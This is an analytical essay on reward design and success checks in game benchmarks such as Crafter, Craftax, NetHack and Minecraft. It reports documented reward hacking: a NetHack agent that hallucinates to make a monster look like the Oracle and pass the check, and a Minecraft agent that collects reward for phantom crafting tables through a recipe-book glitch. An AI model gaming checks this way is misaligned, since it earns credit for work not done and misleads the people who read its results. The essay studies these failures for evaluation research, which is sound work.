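The MineRL bug that gave agents 32 points whenever their number of furnaces went from zero to one also rewarded a change without penalizing its reversal. Subtracting 32 points when the number dropped back to zero would have stopped agents from gaining points by repeating the cycle, but it would also have penalized every agent that put its furnace down to use it. The once-only rule avoids both problems by basing the reward on a quantity that can't decrease, such as the largest number of furnaces the agent has held so far, so losing and regaining a furnace earns no more points.

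So if a list is correctly implemented to reward each achievement only once, an agent cannot earn more points by repeating one. This does not determine which policy is best, and agent B in the Minecraft example never repeats anything for points.

### A risky dungeon

Before Matthews and colleagues raised the weights, agents learned to stay out of Craftax's dungeons. A small calculation suggests that this was not the best policy under the flat reward.

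All the numbers here are invented except the weights. Two easy achievements remain on the surface, worth one point each, and the agent is certain to get them if it tries. The dungeon contains one achievement. An agent that goes down has a 30% chance of unlocking it before a monster kills the character, and either way it doesn't come back up. Leaving health aside, the average number of points is:

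| Plan | Dungeon achievement worth 1 | Dungeon achievement worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the surface | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Go down at once | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Finish the surface, then go down | 2.3 | 4.4 |

Under either weight, the best of the three plans is to collect all the surface achievements first and then go down to the dungeon. Once the agent has nothing left to gain on the surface, it loses no further achievements by dying, so even a small chance of another point is worth taking. The weight only changes how the other two plans compare. Going down at once is worse than staying on the surface under the flat reward, but better when the dungeon achievement is worth eight.

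Health also affects the comparison, because a character with nine health points loses 0.9 reward when it dies. If it could otherwise have kept its full health until the end of the episode, the third plan loses another 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 on average, which reduces its value under the flat reward to 1.67, less than staying. However, a Craftax episode can last 100,000 steps, and a character that dies on the surface before the end loses the 0.9 anyway. Arriving in the dungeon is also an achievement. The flat reward gave one point for it immediately, more than the 0.9 lost by dying, so an agent that had finished everything else would gain by going down even if it were certain to die there.

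Discounting doesn't make avoiding the dungeon optimal either. It reduces the value of distant rewards, which affects the order in which an ideal agent pursues achievements. With γ = 0.99, a point 300 steps away is worth about 0.05 now. If the dungeon entrance is nearby and the remaining surface achievements would take 300 steps, the agent should go down first and may never get the surface ones. But an agent with nothing else to do should still go down eventually.

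More generally, a policy that unlocked every achievement in every episode would be optimal under any positive weights, at least if we ignore discounting and health. Weights can change the best policy only if the achievements compete, for example because the agent runs out of time or because attempting one may kill the character before it can attempt another. In the dungeon example, they compete only if the agent goes down too early.

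The avoidance in Craftax was therefore probably a failure of learning. Early in training, an agent enters the dungeon at arbitrary moments instead of following the third plan. It usually dies there and misses the points it would have earned on the surface. The training algorithm then makes going down less likely, so the agent gets little practice at surviving in the dungeon and its chances there stay poor. In the example, going down at once beats staying only if the chance of success times the weight is more than 2. No chance of success is high enough under the flat reward. With a weight of eight, any chance above 25% is enough, so the agent can learn from badly timed visits too.

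Memory may also be part of the problem. An agent has to know what it has already unlocked to go down at the right moment, and Craftax doesn't show it. Matthews and colleagues found that their agent with memory entered the dungeon considerably more often than the ones without, but this is weak support because memory helps with many other things in the game. A more direct test would train an agent on the flat reward, show it the list of its unlocked achievements, and check whether it starts to go down late in the episode.

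The new weights changed what agents learned both in the dungeon and on the surface. The success rate for defeating a zombie fell as training went on, most of all for the agent with memory. Zombies live only on the surface, and Matthews and colleagues explain that the stronger agents were giving up lower-reward achievements there for higher-reward ones underground. An ideal agent that did not discount future rewards would have had little reason to make this trade, because it could have fought a zombie before going underground.

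Agents trained with the weights still did not get far down, though. Even after ten billion steps of training, the agent with memory did not reach the second floor below the surface. Progress since then has been modest. According to *CODE-SHARP* (2026), no algorithm trained on Craftax is known to have got past the fourth of its nine levels.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

The shaping theorem concerns rewards that a designer adds to a correct objective. An achievement list is more often a proxy for an objective that nobody has written down, such as "is good at exploring and planning". The question is then whether increasing the proxy could ever make the agent worse at the real objective.

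Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable with respect to each other if, for some pair of policies π and π′, the proxy ranks π above π′ and the true reward ranks π′ above π. If there is no such pair, they are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still rank two policies as equal when one is better under the true reward. Flat rewards and the MineRL competition's rewards are hackable with respect to each other because an agent that mines stone in every episode scores higher than one that makes an iron pickaxe in one episode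 out of ten under flat rewards, but lower under the competition's rewards.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. If all three are equally valuable and the proxy rewards only the first two, the rewards are unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the first room, they are hackable, because cleaning just the other two scores less than cleaning just the first but is worth more. A proxy that gives each room one point is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the third room alone then scores less than the first two together but is worth more.

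The same reasoning shows how close in value achievements must be for a flat list to be unhackable. Suppose an agent could choose any subset of 22 achievements, and their true values were evenly spaced from lowest to highest. A reward of one point per achievement is then unhackable only if any eleven achievements are worth at least as much as any other ten. This requires the most valuable achievement to be worth at most about 19% more than the least valuable one. The limit is somewhat looser in Crafter because many subsets are impossible. For example, a diamond always comes with nine other achievements. Still, few people would say that finding a diamond demonstrates only 19% more ability than picking up a sapling.

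These examples involve deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues' main result covers all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities. Over this set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value, so a useful proxy is safe only if it is equivalent to the true reward.

Randomness makes such a difference because it lets an agent mix outcomes. Suppose the true reward is 1 for an iron pickaxe and 2 for a diamond, while the proxy gives one point for a diamond and nothing for a pickaxe. If one policy always ends with nothing, another with a pickaxe and a third with a diamond, the proxy never reverses their true order. Now add a policy that gets a diamond in a quarter of its episodes and nothing in the rest. Its proxy return is 0.25 and its true return is 0.5. The policy that always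 makes a pickaxe has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The general proof uses the fact that a policy's average return is a sum over states and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by the (discounted) number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state. These expected counts make each policy a point in a space, and each reward function defines a direction in that space along which return increases. If two reward functions define different directions, there is always some small step that increases return under one and decreases it under the other. Stochastic policies leave room for such a step because their probabilities can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

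Considering only near-optimal or almost deterministic policies doesn't help, since policies in both sets can still vary in every direction. But for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy exists that is neither equivalent to the true reward nor constant. This includes the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. Some infinite sets also allow such proxies. However, the proof only shows that a suitable proxy exists, and a designer's list of achievements may well not be one.

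This result is less alarming for benchmark designers than it sounds, because it shows only that a pair of wrongly ranked policies exists, and a training run may never come near it. The definition of hackability counts any reversal, however small. It also counts cases nobody would worry about, in which an elaborate behaviour has a low proxy return but a high true return. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents find such policies and how much damage results.

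*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. The definition requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as an existing agent's behaviour. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does, so small reversals among mediocre policies no longer make a proxy hackable.

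An achievement list looks much better by this standard. If it is possible to unlock all 22 Crafter achievements in every episode, the best policy does so, which includes finding a diamond each time. It is hard to see how such an agent could be worse at the game than a typical trained agent, even if it sleeps in the open to unlock "wake up". But the definition is about the policy that maximizes the proxy, and an agent that is still learning can get stuck far from that policy, as the agents that stayed out of Craftax's dungeons probably did.

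## What published results show about scores and ability

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy ranks some pair of policies wrongly, but they did not prove that researchers will ever train such a pair. Published results for Crafter and Craftax come close to an example, because the ranking of the same agents changes when researchers summarize their achievements differently.

### What a single success rate measures

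Hafner's random agent unlocks "wake up" more often than his human experts because a short nap satisfies the check. The success rate for waking up also barely rises with training, though it should rise if it measured skill at sleeping safely. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent on Craftax-Classic for 100 billion steps. Its success rate for waking up was 90.9% after about 131,000 steps, when it still collected wood in fewer than half of its episodes, and 91.7% at the end of training.

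The random agent also beats the experts at "place plant", by 44.6% to 24%. Planting takes one action once the character has a sapling, and the random agent picks that action about once every seventeen steps. It therefore planted a sapling in nearly nine out of ten episodes where it collected one. The experts collected a sapling in 67% of their games but planted one in only about a third of those. They had read the instructions and practised for several hours, so they presumably knew how to plant one. Most likely they saw no point, since a plant takes hundreds of steps to ripen. They also made a wooden pickaxe in every game but a wooden sword, which is made from the same material at the same table, in only 45%.

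A success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent completed an achievement, whether deliberately or by accident. It also depends on whether the agent survived long enough to have the chance. A low rate may only mean that the agent could earn more reward by doing something else.

This applies to trained agents too. The strongest of the 2024 baselines for Craftax, a PPO agent with memory, defeated fewer zombies as it learned to go underground. Matthews and colleagues also found that it ignored "eat plant" entirely, which they call perhaps the hardest achievement in the original Crafter. Eating a plant earns one point and requires the agent to come back hundreds of steps after planting, while entering the dungeon earns three. The agent that ate plants most often used a method called E3B, which adds a reward for moving into unfamiliar situations within an episode. E3B earned significantly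 less reward overall than plain PPO. Anyone who picked an agent by its success at this one difficult task would have picked one of the weaker ones. (The sapling bug that Matthews and colleagues fixed in version 1.5.0 may also have depressed these rates, if the runs predate the fix.)

### Rankings that depend on the summary

Rainbow beat PPO on return in Hafner's results but lost to it on score. Hafner computed returns over the last 100,000 steps of training and scores over the whole million, but this difference alone doesn't explain the reversal. Rainbow also unlocked more achievements over the whole million steps. Adding up the 22 success rates for that period gives Rainbow 5.2 achievements per episode and PPO 4.6.

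Rainbow unlocked more of the easy achievements than PPO. It collected saplings in 97.4% of its episodes, against 66.7% for PPO, and defeated far more zombies. PPO made a wooden pickaxe more than four times as often as Rainbow and placed a stone in 1.7% of its episodes, while Rainbow never placed one. PPO's 1.7% for placing a stone adds 0.99 to the logarithmic sum behind the score, while Rainbow's lead of 31 percentage points on saplings adds 0.37.

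Hafner anticipates this, warning that training agents on the reward but comparing them by the score can change their ranking. Rainbow fits his description of a limited agent that masters the easy tasks fairly well, although he does not say whether limited capacity explains Rainbow's results.

A second reversal in the same paper depends on the "wake up" achievement alone. Hafner also tested RND, an agent that received no reward from the game and sought out images it could not yet predict. RND scored higher than the random agent (2.0 against 1.6) but unlocked fewer achievements per episode (1.9 against 2.3). It woke up in only 7.8% of its episodes, probably because little new happens while the character sleeps. Without this achievement, RND would lead by 1.8 to 1.3. That ranking seems fairer, since RND had learned something about the game and built a table almost four times as often as the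 random agent.

The choice of summary also determines when agents count as having overtaken people. In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, Burchi and Timofte (2025) introduced EMERALD and described it as the first method to surpass human experts on Crafter within 10 million steps. Like DreamerV3 and the earlier Δ-IRIS, EMERALD learns a model of the game and trains inside it. The table shows results for all three methods after 10 million steps, using the larger version of DreamerV3.

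| | Score | Return | Collect diamond | Eat plant | Make iron pickaxe | Place plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5 | 14.3 | 12% | 8% | 26% | 24% |
| DreamerV3 | 39.6 | 15.4 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Δ-IRIS | 42.5 | 16.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| EMERALD | 58.1 | 16.8 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 41.5% | 99.9% |

DreamerV3 and Δ-IRIS had already earned higher returns than the experts without ever making an iron pickaxe. Only EMERALD achieved a higher score than the experts. No agent in the table comes close to them on diamonds and plants, the two achievements the experts found hardest.

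EMERALD's lead in the score is also partly due to simple tasks the experts skipped. If the experts had planted a sapling in every game in which they picked one up, and made a wooden sword in every game, their score would have been more than four points higher, which is over half of EMERALD's margin. EMERALD is still clearly better than the experts at some important tasks, such as making iron tools and defeating skeletons, but the claim that it "surpasses human experts" refers to the geometric mean.

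Outside Hafner's own measures, the choice between a mean and a median can matter even more. *CODE-SHARP* trains an agent on Craftax-Classic using small reward programs written by a language model instead of the game's own rewards. The agent's median success rate over the 22 achievements was 94.8%, compared with 15.8% for OMNI and 8.1% for ELLM, two earlier systems. The mean success rates were 67.2% for CODE-SHARP, 39.2% for OMNI and 39.8% for ELLM. Switching from the median to the mean therefore reduces CODE-SHARP's advantage over the better earlier system from a factor of about six to 1.7, and ELLM moves slightly ahead of OMNI. With 22 achievements, the median lies halfway between the eleventh and twelfth highest rates, so an agent that masters twelve achievements has a high median even if it fails at the other ten.

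### What "solved" means

Matthews and colleagues write that a simple PPO agent solves Craftax-Classic in 51 minutes, defining "solved" as coming within 90% of the maximum return. In an appendix, they report that after a billion steps their PPO agent with memory collected diamonds only somewhat reliably and ate a plant very rarely. They say that the agent "hasn't 'solved' the benchmark by reliably completing every achievement".

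Both statements can be true because the two hardest achievements are worth so little. An agent that always unlocks the other 20 but never finds a diamond or eats a plant still earns 91% of the points, if it stays healthy. An agent can therefore pass a threshold of 90% of the return while always failing the two tasks that best separate strong players from weak ones.

Matthews and colleagues used the word "solved" to justify building a harder game, and an approximate standard was reasonable for that purpose. They expected that Craftax-Classic, released on its own, would soon be solved in the strict sense as well. That has proved harder than they expected, at least for plain PPO. Naderi and colleagues list success rates for their agent that add up to an average of 20.3 achievements per episode after 10 billion steps and 20.8 after 100 billion, or 92% and 94% of the maximum. After 100 billion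 steps, the agent still failed to find a diamond in more than half of its episodes.

The same 90% threshold would be odd in Craftax, the larger game, because an agent could count as having solved the game without winning it. An agent that does everything except defeat the final boss gets 218 of the 226 points, or 96.5%. One that also never damages the boss still gets 92.9%.

No agent is anywhere near that point, but the standard for solving Craftax has already shifted from collecting most of the points to reaching the end of the game. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) built a version of Craftax that gives the agent one of 512 goals at a time, such as holding five pieces of wood or reaching a certain floor. They suggest that an agent able to meet all of these goals could essentially solve the original Craftax if told to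 reach the lowest floor. They also write that no existing method has solved the benchmark, and that its achievements may be too sparse or too poor a signal to lead an agent to the end.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

**Crafter.** Scores have risen a long way since 2021, but part of the rise came from better implementations of old methods. In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023) raised PPO's score from 8.17 to 15.60 with a larger network and two kinds of normalization, overtaking DreamerV3's 14.77. Hafner's PPO agent scored 4.6 after the same million training steps as these agents. Agents labelled "PPO" in results tables can therefore have scores that differ by a factor of more than three.

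EMERALD's score of 58.1 is not directly comparable with the others in this series. Burchi and Timofte trained it for ten times as long and measured its success rates over 256 episodes after training, whereas Hafner's protocol counts every training episode, including the early ones, when the agent performs poorly. The human score of 50.5 also benefits from leaving out early attempts, because it comes from 100 games that the experts played after practising.

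That human score remains the usual reference point. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a language model to plan for a Crafter agent, still treats the human experts as an upper bound, although EMERALD had already passed them on both score and return. The experts were also a weak upper bound because they were five people with several hours of practice.

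In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with five million parameters to play Crafter from text descriptions. It first learned to imitate a model with 27 billion parameters, for which they give a reference level of 12 achievements per episode. It then continued with reinforcement learning and averaged 14.3 achievements near the end of training. This equals the human experts' average return, but the paper does not give a Crafter score. An agent with that average could score anywhere from 21, if it always unlocks the same achievements, to 65, if it unlocks all 22 equally often.

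Naderi and colleagues most closely studied a Craftax-Classic agent saved after 10 billion training steps. It collected a diamond in 35.0% of 10,000 episodes. For the full 100-billion-step run, they report success rates of 41.7% for collecting a diamond and 52.8% for eating a plant.

The later figures are much less certain than they look. Each column in the list comes from a single 65,536-step slice of training, and every percentage in the last column is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that only 36 episodes ended in that slice. If so, 41.7% means the agent found diamonds in 15 of 36 episodes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 58%. Ten times as much training may not have improved the agent's diamond rate at all. It did help with eating plants, since the earlier copy ate one in only about 19% of the 10,000 episodes. These results all come from one training run, so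 another run might do noticeably better or worse.

Agents can find diamonds far more often when they are trained specifically to do so. In *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model read the game's manual and divided a task into skills, each with its own requirements, reward and success check. Reinforcement learning then trained the skills one after another, and the language model corrected its specifications when successful episodes contradicted them. The agent found a diamond in 88.2% of episodes, 1.9 times the rate of the best baseline. CODE-SHARP's agent, which had no particular target and trained for only 100 million steps, reached 16% on average and 39% in its best run.

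The results do not show that SCALAR's agent is more than twice as capable as the one trained by Naderi and colleagues, because SCALAR is given a goal to work towards. A plain PPO agent has to discover by trial and error that diamonds exist, and then earns one point for them, the same as for drinking water. The comparison does suggest that reinforcement learning can reach higher diamond rates in this game than the low ones seen under the standard reward.

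**Craftax.** *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) describes the single-agent game as unsolved, with the best agent averaging 18% of the maximum reward. The top score on the project's scoreboard is only slightly higher, at 19.5%. Researchers still compare methods by this one percentage. For example, *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) reports the average share of the 226 available points that agents trained for a billion steps earn over 100 episodes per run.

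SCALAR's agent reached the Gnomish Mines, the second floor below the surface, in 9.1% of its episodes, while the methods it was compared with never got there. Zabounidis and colleagues call this the first reported success. That claim is slightly too strong, because Matthews and colleagues had reported very rare visits in 2024, but 9.1% is still a real advance. Six of the game's nine floors are deeper than the Mines.

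### The test setup is part of the result

The same agent, scored the same way, can get very different results in different worlds. Matthews and colleagues tested a training method that edits the game's worlds as the agent learns, in one version by swapping random tiles. The agent collected a diamond in more than 30% of the edited worlds but in only 7% of normal ones. They suspect that the edited worlds were easier, perhaps because more resources lay near the starting point. A researcher who reported success rates from training, as Hafner's protocol requires for Crafter, would have overstated this agent's success rate in normal worlds more than fourfold.

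In its longest experiment, *CODE-SHARP* uses a version of Craftax in which the character's health cannot fall below a minimum, so that episodes don't end early. The paper applies the same rule to all the agents it compares, so its own comparison is fair. But its results on tasks in the dungeon and the mines cannot be compared with those of agents that could die there, because early death was the reason agents avoided the dungeon.

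### What the tables leave out

Comparing an agent's success rates with those of random play shows which ones are informative. Hafner's random agent has a rate of 0.0% on twelve of Crafter's 22 achievements, including everything that involves stone, coal or iron. An agent that makes an iron pickaxe in 94% of its episodes, as CODE-SHARP's does, must therefore have learned a long chain of steps. A high rate for waking up or planting a sapling is weak evidence of ability, because random play often achieves both.

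Even informative success rates don't show which achievements an agent unlocked in the same episode. EMERALD unlocked all 22 at least once during its evaluation, but probably never in a single episode, because it collected a diamond in only 0.5% of episodes and ate a plant in 0.1%. If the two were independent, both would happen in about one in 200,000 episodes. The same calculation for the human experts gives about one game in 100, but they unlocked all 22 in five of their 100 games, presumably because a player who survives long enough for one of the two has time for the other.

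A list of achievements also doesn't cover what happens after the last one. Naderi and colleagues found that 69% of their agent's 10,000 episodes ended with the character walking into lava. They learned this from the recorded episodes, because success rates don't show how an episode ends.

How an agent unlocks an achievement can affect everything it does afterwards. Zabounidis and colleagues give the example of an agent that rushes to collect iron and ends up badly hurt next to a monster, but still passes the check for having iron. They therefore trained each skill partly on the rewards of the skills that came after it, which lowers the reward for such a success. Crafter's success rates do not correct for this. Its "wake up" rate counts a night in one of the caves that DreamerV2 dug for shelter the same as a nap in an open field.

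## Success checks that recorded what had not happened

In two documented training runs, one in NetHack and one in Minecraft, the success check credited agents with events that never happened. Crafter's "wake up" check differs because the character has actually slept, even if only for a nap in an open field.

### A hallucinated Oracle

The Oracle is a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels of NetHack's dungeon. One task in the NetHack Learning Environment gives an agent 50 points for getting next to her and nothing for anything else. Reaching her, like winning the game, happens too rarely for an agent to learn from the reward alone. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) added a second reward, derived from a language model, to guide the agent.

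NetHack prints short messages during play, such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues collected messages from an earlier agent's games and asked the language model Llama 2 which message in each pair was the better sign of progress. Llama 2 did not play the game or suggest plans. They then trained a small network on these preferences to score any message. The new agent earned the score of each message it triggered while playing. However, messages with scores in the lower half of the range earned nothing, and repeats quickly lost value (the second occurrence in an episode earned an eighth of the first).

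An agent trained on the task reward alone never found the Oracle. Neither did one trained only on the message reward, according to D'Oro, in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, a post by one of the two lead researchers. With both rewards added together, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, on a task where no method had made real progress without human demonstrations. The researchers then looked at how it was succeeding and saw that it almost never left the first level. It did the following instead:

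1. It stayed alive near the start, often for thousands of steps, until it came across a yellow mold, one of the game's hundreds of kinds of monster.
2. It killed the mold and immediately ate the corpse, which made the character hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees each monster as some other, randomly chosen creature, such as a yeti.
3. It found another monster and stood next to it without attacking.
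4. It waited until the game displayed that monster as the Oracle, at which point the check declared the task complete.

According to D'Oro, the task counts as solved if the Oracle's symbol is in a cell near the agent's symbol. The check therefore uses the map as the player sees it, and hallucination changes what that map shows without changing the creatures on it.

One reader of the post doubted the story because NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster. A 30% chance of seeing the Oracle would therefore take about 137 turns next to a creature that is free to attack, which a beginner's character would rarely survive. One of the lead authors checked and replied that the agent was pressing Enter, which changes the hallucination without any game time passing, so the monster never gets a turn. If every kind is equally likely, the agent has a 50% chance of seeing the Oracle within 267 presses. The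 trick is therefore much safer than it sounds in the paper, where the agent risks dying in the encounter.

Sources give two success rates for this behaviour, 30% and 40%. The 30% is an average over ten training runs in the 2023 paper's experiment, and D'Oro's post repeats it. Dharna and colleagues give 40% in their August 2026 collection *AI Finds A Way*, without saying which run or measurement it comes from. The 30% is the better figure to cite, and it can be checked against the training curves that Klissarov and colleagues released with their code. Neither figure measures how often the agent reached the real Oracle, which must have been close to never.

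### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues use "misalignment by composition" for the general phenomenon in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone lead to unwanted behaviour when added together. D'Oro explains that the message reward gave the agent general skills, which gave it more ways to exploit the task reward. Several of the highest-scoring messages are about killing monsters and two offer the character a corpse to eat, so the message reward probably did teach the agent much of what it needed for the exploit.

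The name is a little misleading, however, because the task reward was already flawed before it was combined with another one. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the task reward and the intended goal were hackable with respect to each other from the start. The agent trained on the task reward alone did not exploit this flaw because it learned nothing. Adding the second reward made the agent capable enough for training to reach a policy that did.

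When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 while largely preserving their meaning, the resulting agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and look for the actual Oracle. D'Oro concludes that engineers can hardly predict which behaviour such a system will learn.

The researchers also corrected the task, so that standing by the Oracle counts only if the character is not hallucinating. The agent with both rewards still succeeded, though less often than before. Their claim to have made the first progress without demonstrations therefore still holds, but the evidence for it is this retest and the reworded prompt rather than the original 30%. They call the corrected task "un-hackable", which is optimistic because the new condition rules out only the one exploit they had seen.

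*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) reports performance equal to Motif's on a range of NetHack's sparse-reward tasks, without needing a large dataset collected in advance. For the Oracle task, a comparison with Motif means little unless the reader knows which version of the success check scored each agent.

### Phantom items in Minecraft

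OpenAI's VPT agent plays Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) first trained a foundation model to imitate about 70,000 hours of gameplay videos from the internet. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, rewarding it for the items a player needs along the way.

The agent could earn one point for each of eight kinds of wooden and stone items, including the crafting table. Coal and torches were worth two points each, and iron ore, iron ingots and an iron pickaxe were worth four each. Three diamonds were worth eight points together, and a diamond pickaxe was worth another eight. Points for items that a player collects in bulk were divided by the expected quantity, so each log earned an eighth of a point, up to eight logs. The total was 40, but the agent could exceed it by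 collecting extra diamonds and diamond pickaxes, which had no limit.

Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch that undermined this reward. In Minecraft's recipe book, a player can click on an item to have the game lay out its ingredients in the crafting grid. If the player closes the inventory before the ingredients appear, the item can show up in the inventory even though nobody has crafted it. The player loses no materials and can't use the item. The game doesn't record a crafting event, but the reward code detected the item in the inventory and gave the reward anyway.

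The agent learned to collect the point for a crafting table this way. A phantom table cannot be placed on the ground, and without a placed table the agent cannot make a wooden pickaxe or get stone or iron. In OpenAI's reward, 36 of the 40 points come after the table, so the glitch earned the agent one easy point but put those 36 out of reach.

This was a poor choice even for an agent that discounts future rewards. A skilled player needs about 420 actions to get from a crafting table to wooden tools. With OpenAI's discount factor of 0.999, the point for a wooden pickaxe is still worth about 0.66 when the player makes the table, and later items add more. But an agent that has hardly ever made a pickaxe cannot have learned this. For such an agent, a real table and a phantom one both earn one point, and the phantom takes less effort. Rewarding only one table probably made matters worse, because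 once the phantom has used up the point, making a real table earns nothing until the agent also learns to use it.

### Why one model avoided the glitch

Baker and colleagues trained a second version, the early-game model. Before reinforcement learning, they gave the foundation model extra practice at imitating videos with descriptions such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1", in which players start from scratch and soon craft a table and simple tools. According to Dharna and colleagues, this version did not come to rely on the glitch. They think the model already tended to craft properly, so it obtained real tables and went on to the larger rewards that depend on them. If it came across the glitch later, using it would have lowered its total reward.

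The early-game model had only a modest head start. In tests, a larger copy of the foundation model made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for human players. The extra practice raised that rate by a factor of 2.5 but produced no new skills, so the early-game model was not yet making wooden tools either. Baker and colleagues also penalized both versions during reinforcement learning for departing from their starting behaviour, which may have helped the early-game model keep crafting properly until doing so led to rewards. By the end of training, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

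The two accounts differ about the version without the extra practice. Dharna and colleagues write that it failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe, and that the researchers suspected the glitch was the main reason. In the 2022 paper, the same kind of run got much further, earning about 13 points, mining iron ore and making furnaces, but it never smelted iron. Baker and colleagues suggest that the foundation model was too unlikely to try smelting in the first place, and they do not mention the recipe book in their explanation.

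Mining iron ore takes a stone pickaxe, which takes a real crafting table, so the published agent must have used a real table at some point, not just phantom ones. Perhaps the 2026 account is about an earlier run. Jeff Clune worked on both papers, so the story probably comes from somebody who was there, but four years had passed. The published agent may also have been collecting phantom furnaces, which would explain why it never smelted anything, but neither paper reports this. There is little doubt that the glitch existed, but it is unclear how much of the published agent's failure it explains.

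### Later achievements as a partial safeguard

Judging by the early-game model, a chain of achievements offers some protection against false successes. If each item is needed to make the next, an agent that fakes one can't earn the rewards for the later ones. This works even if the designers didn't anticipate the exploit, because the agent can't build with an item it doesn't have.

The strength of the protection depends on how many points each item is worth. Under the MineRL competition's rewards, over 99% of the points come after the crafting table. With one point per item, as for DreamerV3, the share is 67%. But these later points only influence an agent that sometimes earns them during training, which is why the same chain could protect one version of VPT and not the other.

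Later achievements also can't expose a false success if none of them depend on it. Crafter's "wake up" is not a requirement for anything else, so an agent that gets credit for a nap is not held back later. The Oracle task consists of a single achievement and ends as soon as the check accepts it. OpenAI's chain ends with the diamond pickaxe, and there was no limit on how many the agent could be rewarded for. If the glitch had worked for diamond pickaxes, the agent might have collected eight points for each phantom one until the episode ended.

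### Checks that read a trace

Both checks tested for a side effect of the event they were meant to detect. Meeting the Oracle puts a symbol on the map, and crafting a table puts an item in the inventory. Such a side effect is usually the easiest thing for a programmer to check. It reliably indicates the event in normal play, but both agents found a way to produce it without the event.

Both games had better information available. NetHack has to track what each monster really is to work out its attacks, and Minecraft did not count the phantom table as crafted. But VPT sometimes took items from chests in villages, and a check based on crafting events would give no credit for a tool found there. Whether that is the right result depends on whether the designer wants the agent to make a tool or just to have one.

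A second measurement would have revealed either fault. The Oracle never lives above the fifth level, so recording the dungeon level at each success would have shown that something was wrong. An agent that keeps obtaining crafting tables but never a wooden pickaxe should also raise suspicion.

### Are these just bugs?

Both cases are arguably ordinary programming errors, of the kind people fix when they find them. Correcting the Oracle task required one extra condition and no new theory of rewards.

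The error is hard to find. The NetHack Learning Environment came out in 2020, and the fault went unreported for about three years because no agent was good enough to run into it. Klissarov and colleagues tried several other exploration methods on the task, as well as a version of their own method that gave every message the same score, and none made meaningful progress. Agents guided by the largest version of Llama 2 passed the check much more consistently than agents guided by the two smaller versions. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of exploits, since a more capable search may turn up one that earlier methods missed.

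Klissarov and colleagues altered the game so that their agent could eat any item it carried, which the standard version mostly prevents. This complicates the comparison with earlier agents, because if the hallucination trick depended on the change, agents in previous papers could not have learned it however capable they were. But the other methods in the same paper presumably played the altered game too, and they failed.

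The Minecraft case shows that stronger agents do not always exploit more, since the version with more practice at the basics avoided the glitch while the weaker one got stuck in it. Exploitation seems to depend on whether the agent can carry out the exploit and whether it can already earn more by doing the task properly. The recipe-book glitch takes only a few clicks, so a weak agent can learn it, while a better one can move on to earning more from the task itself. The hallucination trick takes considerable skill, but less than fighting through at least four levels of dungeon. A more capable agent might have gone straight to the real Oracle, as the agent with the reworded prompt learned to do.

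The argument from stronger agents is right about old checks in a limited sense. A check may have no recorded false successes only because no agent tested on it could produce one. The Oracle check had an apparently clean record until 2023, but this was almost no evidence that the check was reliable, because agents without human demonstrations had hardly ever triggered it. It is fair to call the fault a bug, but its first sign was a success rate that looked like a breakthrough, and the researchers discovered the truth only because they were curious enough to watch the agent.

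### How common is this?

Neither case shows much about how often success checks fail. Dharna and colleagues gathered their 26 anecdotes partly from public sources and partly by asking researchers for stories in which AI surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour could be seen as unsafe. Researchers had little reason to send stories about checks that worked. There is also no count of the training runs behind the stories, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

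The bias could go in either direction. Researchers are more likely to retell the story of a hallucinated Oracle than that of a dull error in an item counter, which makes exploits look more common and more ingenious than they are. But a team that reads only its success rates will not notice a false one and will publish it as an ordinary result.

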